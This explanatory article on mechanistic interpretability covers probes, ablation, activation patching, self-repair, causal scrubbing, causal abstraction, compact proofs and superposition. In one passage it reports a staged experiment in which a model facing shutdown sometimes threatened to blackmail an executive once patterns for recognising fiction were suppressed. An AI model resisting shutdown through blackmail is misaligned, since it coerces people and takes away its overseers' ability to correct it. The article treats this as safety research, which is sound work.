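# Opening neural networks as black boxes: dividing trained models into parts whose roles can be checked

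## What makes a trained network a black box, and what would it mean to open it?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them on many examples until the outputs are mostly right. The large language models behind today's chatbots are such networks, with billions of weights. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

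"Black box" is a slightly misleading name for a trained network, because anyone with the file can read every weight, record every intermediate number for a given input, and rerun the computation with one number changed. But they have no account of what the numbers are for. Ordinary software comes with such an account. When a character in a video game speaks a line of dialogue, for example, it is because a person programmed that line in. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with AI systems, which are "grown more than they are built", a phrase from the researcher Chris Olah. Developers set the conditions for growth, and when they look inside afterwards they find vast matrices of numbers.

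### How training sets the numbers

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in some numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest alone:

h = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

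The result h is the neuron's activation. The weights are fixed after training, while activations change with each input. A layer is a group of neurons that take the same numbers as input, and their activations are the input to the next layer. Layers between the input and the output are called "hidden", which means only that the training examples do not specify what their activations should be.

Training usually begins with random weights. The procedure runs examples through the network and measures how far the outputs fall from the desired ones. That distance is the error, or loss, L. Then it works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little way in the better direction:

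w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step.

Applying this rule a great many times produces a network that performs the task. In its basic form, the rule depends only on the error. It does not reward a neuron for representing something a person would recognise, or for doing one job rather than several. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) similarly describes developers as designing the rules of training but not the particular behaviours that result. Developers can also sell a network without understanding those behaviours, and according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), in almost all cases they do not understand them.

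### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)
h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Output with h₂ removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

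The network outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. This describes its behaviour, but explaining that behaviour requires dividing the network into components and saying what each contributes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) uses "component" for anything inside the network that takes in a signal, processes it and puts out an activation. A component can be as small as a neuron or as large as a whole layer. Here the two hidden neurons are the obvious choice.

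A component's role includes both what makes it active and how the rest of the network uses its output. The neuron h₂ is active only when both inputs are 1, and the network's output then subtracts twice its activation. So h₂ seems to detect when both inputs are 1 and cancel an answer that would otherwise be too high. We can check this by deleting the neuron. When h₂ is fixed at zero, the output for (1,1) rises from 0 to 2 and the other three outputs stay the same, as expected if h₂ has this role.

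The other neuron, h₁, counts how many inputs are on. It is easy to mistake for a detector of "a or b", because it is active on exactly the three inputs for which "a or b" is true, and someone who recorded only whether it was on or off would find no exception. But such a detector would have an activation of 1 on the input (1,1), which would make the output 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. The real output is 0, because h₁ is 2 on that input. The mistake shows up only when one follows the value of h₁ into the next step of the calculation, where it is combined with h₂. The two components interact in that step, and the factor of 2 on h₂ makes sense only because it cancels the count of 2 from h₁.

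A different network, with output ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), gives the same four answers. Its first neuron detects "a without b", its second detects "b without a", and neither counts how many inputs are on. Both networks have zero error on the four cases, so training on those cases alone provides no basis for preferring either. But if a and b are both one half, the first network's output is 1 and the second's is 0. This difference could be predicted from the networks' internals, but not from the four correct answers alone.

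### Behaviour, self-report and internals

The usual way to study a model is to test it by supplying inputs and grading the outputs. Testing is indispensable, but a model can score well by relying on something nobody intended. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a more worrying case, a staged scenario in which the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. The model never threatened blackmail. But before it wrote anything, its activations contained patterns that the researchers had linked to the words "fake" and "fictional". When they switched off these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Switching patterns off may disturb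 other parts of the computation, so the experiment does not establish how the model would act in a real office. Still, it is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the model's clean record in the original test.

One can also ask a language model to explain itself. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compared such an explanation with the model's internals for the sum 36 + 59. When asked how it reached 95, Claude described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. Inside the model, the researchers found two parallel paths, one computing a rough total and the other the exact last digit. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people but had to learn to do arithmetic without that guide, in which case its wrong explanation was not deceitful.

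Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI considers this text useful for spotting deception but warns that relying on it entirely would be brittle. Any self-report is also limited in how much it could cover. In Anthropic's 2026 experiments, the patterns that a model could readily report made up less than a tenth of its internal activity. Amodei compares asking a model about its own deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists. How they answer may reveal something, but nobody would depend on it.

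Examining a network's internals avoids both difficulties but has drawbacks of its own. Some methods use the internals without showing how they work. Cirillo and colleagues distinguish mechanistic work from older techniques that highlight which parts of an input, such as which pixels of an image, most affected the output. Those techniques leave out what happens between input and output. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, then test the hypotheses and revise whichever step went wrong. They distinguish this from starting with a human concept and searching the network for a match, which can miss mechanisms nobody thought to look for.

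In one such test on a language model, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found an intermediate step that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with the corresponding pattern for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is evidence that Claude used the intermediate step rather than recalling a memorised answer. In 2025, understanding the method's result for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort, and the method captured only a fraction of the computation.

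For Amodei, the main reason to open the black box is safety, since developers who cannot see how a model works struggle to rule out harmful behaviour that has not yet appeared. The same opacity keeps AI out of some uses, such as mortgage assessments where the law requires an explanation. A more everyday motive is debugging. Anthropic traced some of Claude's invented answers to a mechanism that recognises familiar names and suppresses the model's default reply of "I don't know". This can happen even when the model has no other information about the person, and it then makes up an answer. Scientists are also interested because networks sometimes find methods that people did not have in mind. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). Researchers discovered only afterwards that it had learned to use Fourier transforms,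 a technique for breaking signals into waves.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design with more kinds of parts than the little network above. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the research paper behind Anthropic's experiments on reportable patterns, describes the stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the start the list holds little more than the identity of the token. Each layer then adds to it, typically in two steps:

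x′ = x + (what the attention heads add)
x″ = x′ + (what the MLP neurons add)

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head scores that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream. MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons work at one position at a time and resemble h₁ and h₂. Each computes an activation from the stream and adds something back in proportion to it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the final list into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A further step turns the logits into probabilities, whose ratios depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "Austin" is 2 higher than the logit for "Sacramento", then "Austin" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable.

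A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour. In the two-neuron example the circuit is the whole network. In a transformer it should be a small part, and OpenAI found a compact one by training small language models with most of their weights forced to zero. The task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two MLP neurons in the first layer process the opening mark. One detects a quotation mark, and the other distinguishes single from double. Ten layers later, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. These few parts can do the task without the rest of the model, and the model fails at it if their connections are deleted. The task is very simple, and the researchers built the model to be easy to interpret, but large parts of its computation remain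 unexplained.

### Where the field and its name came from

The idea of examining single units developed in image recognition. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), then at Google, trace their work to experiments in 2015 that tried to visualise how networks process images and produced the psychedelic pictures known as DeepDream. By 2017, similar techniques could show what individual neurons responded to. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) combined these images with estimates of how much each neuron contributed to the final answer. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, a user could see that a detector for floppy ears had been active, where in the image it had responded, and how much it had contributed to the network's score for that breed. The estimates were made by a rough method, multiplying activation by the rate at which the output changes with it, and the article acknowledged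 that there was probably no fully correct method yet. Meanwhile, language researchers were asking similar questions about their own networks, and in 2018 they held the first BlackBoxNLP workshop.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) turned the approach into a research programme based on three claims: features, meaning directions in a layer's activations, are the fundamental units of networks; weights connect features into circuits that people can study and understand; and similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and had only anecdotal evidence for the third, from a few simple features. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" around the same time to distinguish the study of circuits from the pixel-highlighting methods then dominant in computer vision, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe,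 2024). In its strictest technical sense, the term requires a claim about causes inside the network, but people now also use it for any study of internals, for the work of one particular community, or for interpretability in general. Olah and colleagues argued that a claim about a circuit should be falsifiable, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change.

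## How can a claim about a part's role be tested?

Predicting what an edit will change is a demanding standard, and researchers often support claims about a component with much weaker evidence. Someone who says that a neuron "represents Texas" may have shown only that its activation goes up when the text is about Texas. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate several claims that tend to run together in such sentences. From weakest to strongest, they are:

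| Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| The information is present | Someone can read it off the activations |
| The network uses it | Changing it changes later activations or the output in the expected way |
| The part has a particular role | An experiment on which rival accounts of the role predict different results |
| The roles form an organisation | Interventions on several parts, or on the paths between them, that show which depend on which |
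| The organisation holds across conditions | The same account works for other inputs, tasks, training runs or models |

Hu and colleagues describe the process as recursive and do not expect every study to follow the table in order, because a result near the bottom can lead a researcher to reconsider the choice of component. For example, if an algorithm stays much the same as models get larger but different attention heads carry it out, the individual head was the wrong component to explain. Hu and colleagues also warn that all these inferences depend on how the researcher took the measurement.

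### Reading information out of the activations

The usual tool for the first claim is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations. Suppose we want to know whether a language model registers that a sentence is in the past tense. We run the model on a few thousand labelled sentences, record the list of activations x at one layer, and fit weights v and a constant c so that

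P(past tense) = σ(v·x + c), where σ squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1,

is high for past-tense sentences and low for the rest. If the probe also does well on sentences left out of its training, the activations contain information about tense.

A probe can show that information is readable from a network, but the network itself may never read it. Suppose the two-neuron network described earlier had a third neuron, h₃ = ReLU(a), with an output weight of zero. A probe could recover the input a from h₃ without error, even though h₃ would have no effect on the output. Trained networks also contain unused information. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require, and others in which a probe's accuracy poorly predicted how much a property mattered to the model's behaviour.

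What we learn from a probe also depends on how powerful it is. A linear probe cannot work out "exactly one of a and b" from a and b, but it can from h₁ and h₂, since the answer is h₁ − 2h₂. Its success shows that the hidden layer has done part of the calculation. A more flexible probe would succeed on the raw inputs too, by doing the whole calculation itself, so we would learn nothing about the network.

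The next step is to change the information a model represents and see whether its behaviour changes. *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* describes experiments that do this with properties such as part of speech or sentiment. It also notes that researchers had no systematic way to tell how well these alterations work.

### Removing a part

Ablation is a blunter intervention. The researcher runs the network on an input and records the output, then runs it again on the same input but overwrites one component's activation before the later layers use it. The effect of the ablation is the difference between the two outputs.

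The result depends on what replaces the activation. Zero ablation sets it to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation uses the value it had on some other, randomly chosen input. In the two-neuron network, h₂ is 0 on three of the four inputs and 1 on the last, so its mean is 0.25. The three methods give:

| Input (a, b) | Normal output | h₂ set to zero | h₂ set to its mean | h₂ resampled |
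| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 or −2 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 or −1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 or 0 |

Zero ablation gives the clearest result here, but only because h₂ is zero when it is inactive. Many components have no such inactive value. Mean ablation sets h₂ to 0.25, a value it never takes on any input. Resampling always uses a value that occurs, but the results are noisy, so one has to average over many draws.

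*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling because of what researchers mean when they call a component unimportant. They usually mean that its activation carries no information relevant to the task, and rarely that the network would work with the component deleted. Resampling comes much closer to testing the first claim, because it keeps the activation's typical range of values and destroys only their connection to the current input.

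### Copying an activation from another run

Activation patching uses two prompts chosen to differ in one respect. Take the earlier question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the same question about Oakland, where the answer is Sacramento. The measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Austin" minus the logit for "Sacramento". The procedure has three runs:

1. Run the model on the Dallas prompt (the clean run), and save its activations. Say the logit difference is 3.
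2. Run it on the Oakland prompt (the corrupted run). Say the difference is −1.
3. Run the Oakland prompt again, but at one component put in the activation saved from the Dallas run. Say the difference is now 2.

The share of the gap that this one activation closes is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 0.75.

A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a recovery of 1 means it fully restored the preference for Austin. Recovery can fall outside that range, and the recoveries of different components need not add up to 1, because components interact. In terms of probabilities, the patch took the model from favouring Sacramento by about 2.7 to 1 to favouring Austin by about 7.4 to 1, compared with 20 to 1 in the clean run.

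The second prompt determines which components the experiment can find. Both prompts require a capital as the answer, so any component that detects this requirement has the same activation in both runs. Patching it changes nothing, even if the component is essential. Hu and colleagues note that results can vary with the corruption used and with how success is measured.

Patching in this direction tests whether a component is sufficient, meaning that restoring it alone brings the answer back. The reverse experiment, copying from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree. Suppose either of two attention heads can supply "Texas" without the other. Restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one does no damage, so a researcher who tested only for necessity would miss both heads. If the answer instead needs both heads, corrupting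 either one ruins it, but restoring only one has no effect, so a researcher who tested only for sufficiency would miss them.

To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers ablate everything outside it, and to test whether it is necessary, they ablate the circuit itself. OpenAI's circuit for closing quotation marks passed both tests. A circuit can pass both and still include components that contribute almost nothing. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal statistical tests to circuits that other researchers had published. In two of them, removing 20% of the connections barely changed how well the circuit matched the full model.

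### From an effect to a role

Removing a component can show that it matters but not what it does, because many different roles would produce the same drop in performance. Hu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to state the operation they think a component performs and to predict which later quantities should change and which should not.

An induction head is an attention head that helps to continue repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier and the text has reached "A" again, the head raises the probability of "B". Words often consist of several tokens, so the head might be copying one token or a whole word. To find out which, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* patches the head's output into an unrelated text. Both accounts predict that the next token of the copied word becomes more likely, so measuring that effect can't distinguish them, however precise the measurement. Only the whole-word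 account predicts that the token after that becomes more likely too.

Working out how roles fit together takes combinations of interventions, which Hu and colleagues illustrate with an example from mice. During the delay before a mouse makes a movement, neurons on both sides of a motor area show activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover by the end of the delay. The two experiments together, but neither alone, suggest that each side can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

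### When later parts compensate

That recovery is also a reason to be cautious about ablation, because language models do something similar. Researchers first noticed it in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in a circuit that identifies which person in a sentence receives something. When they removed the heads that normally supplied the name, other heads began to supply it.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared two measures of a layer's importance in a model with 7 billion parameters, using factual prompts such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. The direct effect is the layer's own contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when one ablates the layer and lets all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct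 effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also deprives later layers of whatever they needed from it.

After the team ablated an attention layer, two changes partly compensated for the loss. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which an earlier proposal had suggested as the cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and so might teach it to cope with missing parts.

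Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to a million tokens of ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, then

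self-repair = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The effect appeared in many later-layer heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete, and it varied too much from token to token to be described by a fixed percentage, such as 70% for every late head. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair turns out to be an accident of arithmetic. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If r is the old size divided by the new one, then

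change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × (change in direct effect).

With r = 1.02, an original logit of 15 and a direct effect of 0.5 removed, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, instead of the −0.5 expected without rescaling. A 2% rescaling therefore hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has taken over its role. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. Zero ablation is especially prone to this problem. For one head in a small model, on the tokens where it contributed most, rescaling amplified the remaining logits every time after zero ablation and 91% of the time after resampling.

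Another part of the apparent repair comes from neurons that partly cancel the outputs of earlier components. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. This hardly counts as repair, because the neuron was already reducing the head's effect before the head was removed.

A small ablation effect is poor evidence that a component is unimportant, because the component may do a great deal in the intact network and have a substitute in the damaged one. Rushing and Nanda go further and say that it becomes unclear what the component's "true effect" is. If a head contributes a lot but later parts fully replace it when it is removed, it can be called important or dispensable, depending on whether the question is about the intact network or the ablated one. An ablation that changes little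 therefore weakens the claim that a head is necessary much more than it weakens claims about what the head normally contributes.

Self-repair after an ablation probably harms circuit research moderately. The repair is usually partial, and a few components matter far more than the rest, so they tend to stand out even when an ablation understates their importance. A search is more likely to misclassify borderline components. To reduce these errors, researchers can report both direct and total effects, hold the rescaling fixed during an ablation, or ablate a suspected backup along with the original component.

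### Scrubbing a whole explanation

An explanation usually assigns roles to several components and describes how they connect, and separate ablations do not show whether the whole explanation holds. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey, criticizes most studies for evaluating their explanations in ad hoc ways, which makes them hard to compare. Causal scrubbing is Redwood Research's attempt at a general procedure. The researcher draws the explanation as a small diagram of computations and matches each node to a part of the network. The diagram determines which activations should be interchangeable.

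The resampling rule replaces each activation the network needs with the activation from a randomly chosen input on which the explanation gives that node the same value. If the explanation treats a part as irrelevant, its activation can come from any input. The same rule then applies to whatever feeds into the replaced part, and so on back to the input. If the explanation is right, these replacements should preserve the network's performance.

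The resampling rule exposes the earlier mistake of taking h₁ in the two-neuron network for a detector of "a or b". An "or" detector has the same value on (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), so the rule allows h₁ to come from any of those three. For the input (1,1), h₁ will then be 1, 1 or 2, while h₂, which detects "a and b", has to stay at 1. The outputs are −1, −1 and 0, and the first two are wrong. If the claim is instead that h₁ counts how many of a and b are on, only (0,1) and (1,0) can be swapped. Since h₁ is 1 on both, the output is always correct.

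Redwood Research applied this to a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. They report that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one. The third checks that the nesting depth never goes negative. The explanation also describes how those heads get their information. The score runs from 0%, for a model whose labels have been shuffled, to 100%, for the untouched model. With the details of the first two heads included, the explanation recovered 88% of performance. With the details of the third head instead, it recovered 84%, and with the details of all three, 72%. Scores fall as explanations become more specific because each added detail allows more replacements. In the most detailed version, a single run could mix activations from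 51 inputs.

The second case was induction in a two-layer model with attention heads and no MLPs. In the textbook account, a first-layer head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head uses these marks to find what followed the current token last time. On text where induction was likely to help, this account recovered 35% of performance. The team then allowed the induction head to match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let more of the first layer's output through, and gave special treatment to three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. The revised account recovered 86%. The textbook account was a good start but left out most of what the heads were doing, and ordinary ablations had not made that obvious.

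Scores such as 72% or 86% are hard to interpret. One author admitted in a comment a few months later that they had been wrong to think they knew what such scores meant. Part of the difficulty is that 0% is the model's performance with shuffled labels. A confident model does far worse on shuffled labels than a cautious constant guess, so an explanation can score well above 0% while the scrubbed model still does worse than that guess.

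High scores can also mislead. If two features nearly always occur together in the data, scrubbing barely distinguishes a detector of one from a detector of the other. Scrubbing can only use inputs in the dataset, and for a very specific claim there may be no second input with the required property. It also doesn't test how a node computes its output. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* points out that the claim "this part sorts a list" passes whichever sorting method the part uses. The same post constructs false explanations that pass because improvements on some inputs cancel out errors on others.

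Some readers had the opposite worry, that the method sets the bar too high for a useful circuit. The best reply, made in a comment under *Practical Pitfalls*, is that scrubbing only tests a prediction that the explanation already implies. It is hard to see how the explanation could be true if that prediction fails badly. Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, later judged the measure the most reasonable one available, but considered its main results negative. He said it convinced the team that their explanations were not very faithful, and they gave up this kind of research within months. That seems a strong conclusion to draw from two small models, though Shlegeris also thought that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a larger one.

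### Swapping values to get a new answer

Scrubbing makes replacements that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Another test makes replacements that should change the answer, and checks that it changes to the right one. An early version of this approach appeared in 2020, and Geiger and colleagues then developed its theory in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) and later papers. They treat both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with an equation for computing each one from the others. Intervening on a variable means discarding its equation and fixing its value. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on matching variables have matching effects.

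The main test is the interchange intervention, which fixes a part's value to the one it had in a run on a different input. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and the hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y and then S + z. One group of activations seems to hold S. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 9).

- In the algorithm, S is 4 + 5 = 9 on the source. Putting that into the base calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12.
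- In the network, copy the suspected activations from the source run into the base run and read the output.

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. If the activations hold y + z instead, the output will be 1 + 14 = 15. If they hold only y, it will be 1 + 5 + 3 = 9. If the output is still 6, the network does not use them for this sum. The unaltered network gives the right sum in all these cases, so ordinary testing cannot tell them apart. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a similar example with a logical task, in which a network with perfect accuracy fails the swap test for the algorithm someone might naturally attribute to it.

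A single swap is weak evidence, so researchers make many and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this proportion to measure how closely an algorithm describes a network when the match is imperfect. It also extends the swap to variables spread over many neurons by first converting the activations to a different set of coordinates.

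The weak point is matching the algorithm to the network. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that the researcher has to work out which matchings to test, and that a bad choice can miss a structure that is there. A failed swap may therefore mean that the algorithm is wrong or that the researcher tested the wrong matching. Searching over translations helps, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warns that the translation may be so complicated that it gives little insight into the network, and if there is no limit on its complexity, a match no longer rules anything out. Like scrubbing, the method also covers only the inputs and swaps that researchers try.

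### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

A proof can cover every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose to judge an explanation by how much it shortens a proof that the model performs well. The thing to prove is a lower bound b on accuracy over a specified set of inputs:

average accuracy ≥ b.

One can always prove a model's accuracy without understanding the model, by running it on every input and counting the correct answers. This proof gives the exact accuracy but is far too long for any realistic model. At the other extreme, a proof that accuracy is at least zero is trivial but uninformative. A good explanation of the model should allow a proof that is both short and informative.

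The team tried this on 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and one attention head. The models had to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. When the team took the models apart, they found that the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

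There are 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible inputs. But the head's output is a weighted average of what it attends to, and this lets one prove that the model handles a mixed sequence correctly if it handles certain simpler ones, with at most three different numbers in them. That alone makes the proof millions of times cheaper. To shorten it further, the researchers replaced parts of the calculation with approximations based on their explanation, and assumed the worst about whatever the approximation left out. The guarantees, averaged over all 151 models, were:

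| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also approximate parts of the calculation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without one refinement | 34.9% | 2 million |

The refinement in the third row uses the fact that some quantities barely change as one of the numbers varies. It doubles the guarantee with about the same amount of computation, as one would hope from an accurate understanding of the model. Gross and colleagues also compared proofs that assume the attention scores depend only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better for models that fit this assumption more closely. The relationship was loose, and in the clearest case the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

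Gross and colleagues describe such a proof as a worst-case ablation. Scrubbing fills the unexplained parts with random values that really occur, while a proof has to allow for the most damaging values possible, so its guarantee covers every input. (Some methods for splitting up a network's weights search for a damaging ablation without proving it the worst, which takes less computation.) But allowing for the worst case quickly becomes a problem. When the team approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in networks don't build up. If so, even a correct account of a large model could fail to yield a useful proof.

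*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade mechanistic explanations found by any other method, because such proofs favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. But the theorem concerns only the model's performance on the chosen inputs, and it can be proved without any explanation by checking every input. A proof is therefore evidence of understanding only if it takes less computation than checking them all. So far, this reduction has been shown in a model with no MLP layers on a simple task, and Gross and colleagues learned nothing qualitatively new from the proofs about how the model works.

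## Are individual neurons the right parts?

Every test described so far begins with a component the researcher has already chosen. Neurons are the obvious choice because they are already part of the network, so finding them takes no extra training. Yet by 2023 much of the field regarded them as the wrong parts to study. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and similar tools, which learn a new set of components from the network's activations. In 2025 and 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

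### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A well-known problem case is a neuron in an image-recognition network. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) quotes a 2017 article that describes the neuron as responding to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. According to the article, this suggests that "neurons are not necessarily the right semantic units for understanding neural nets". Researchers now call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

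The neuron might detect something that cats and cars have in common. *What are polysemantic neurons* considers sleekness, but a neuron that detected sleekness should also respond to snakes and ferrets. When researchers generated many images that strongly activated neurons like this one, they got only cats and cars. This rules out sleekness, but not every other property the two might share.

*Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Olah and colleagues, gave a second example. In the image network InceptionV1, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons that otherwise responded to dogs. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls finding this with Olah in 2019. They concluded that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it from the combination. If networks commonly work like this, nobody can find such features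 by looking at one neuron at a time.

Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. According to Cammarata, when Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) scored the neurons of a small one-layer model for interpretability, the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

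A language model has far too many neurons to study by hand, so OpenAI's project used automated descriptions. One model takes passages that activate a neuron and writes a short description of what they share. Another model gets only the description and some text, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. The description's score measures how closely these predictions match the real activations. Later versions generate several descriptions and keep the best, and the research lab Transluce chooses from 20 per neuron. A low score may mean that the neuron has no simple role, or that the model writing the descriptions missed it.

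### How five features fit into two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how this can happen in a network small enough to analyse. The input x is a list of features, each of which is usually zero. The network squeezes the list into a shorter one, h, and then tries to recover the original:

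h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W is the direction representing one feature. The entries of WᵀW measure how much those directions overlap, and b is a constant added to each output. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, giving more weight to more important features.

In two dimensions, only two of the five features can have directions at right angles to each other. When features were often present together, the trained network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

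In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If each has length 1, two neighbours overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and two features that are not neighbours overlap by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. Let b be −0.31 for every feature. If only one feature is present, with value 1, its own output is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. Each neighbour gets 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and the other two get −0.81 − 0.31 = −1.12, which ReLU turns into 0. So the network recovers the right feature, although too weakly, and reports nothing else. Results are less reliable when two features are present:

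| Features present | Output for those features | Output for absent features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.69 | 0 |
| Two neighbours | 1.00 each | 0 |
| Two that are not neighbours | 0 each | 0.31 for the feature between them, 0 for the rest |

In the last row, each feature's own signal is 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, so ReLU sets both to zero, leaving only a faint signal for a feature that isn't present.

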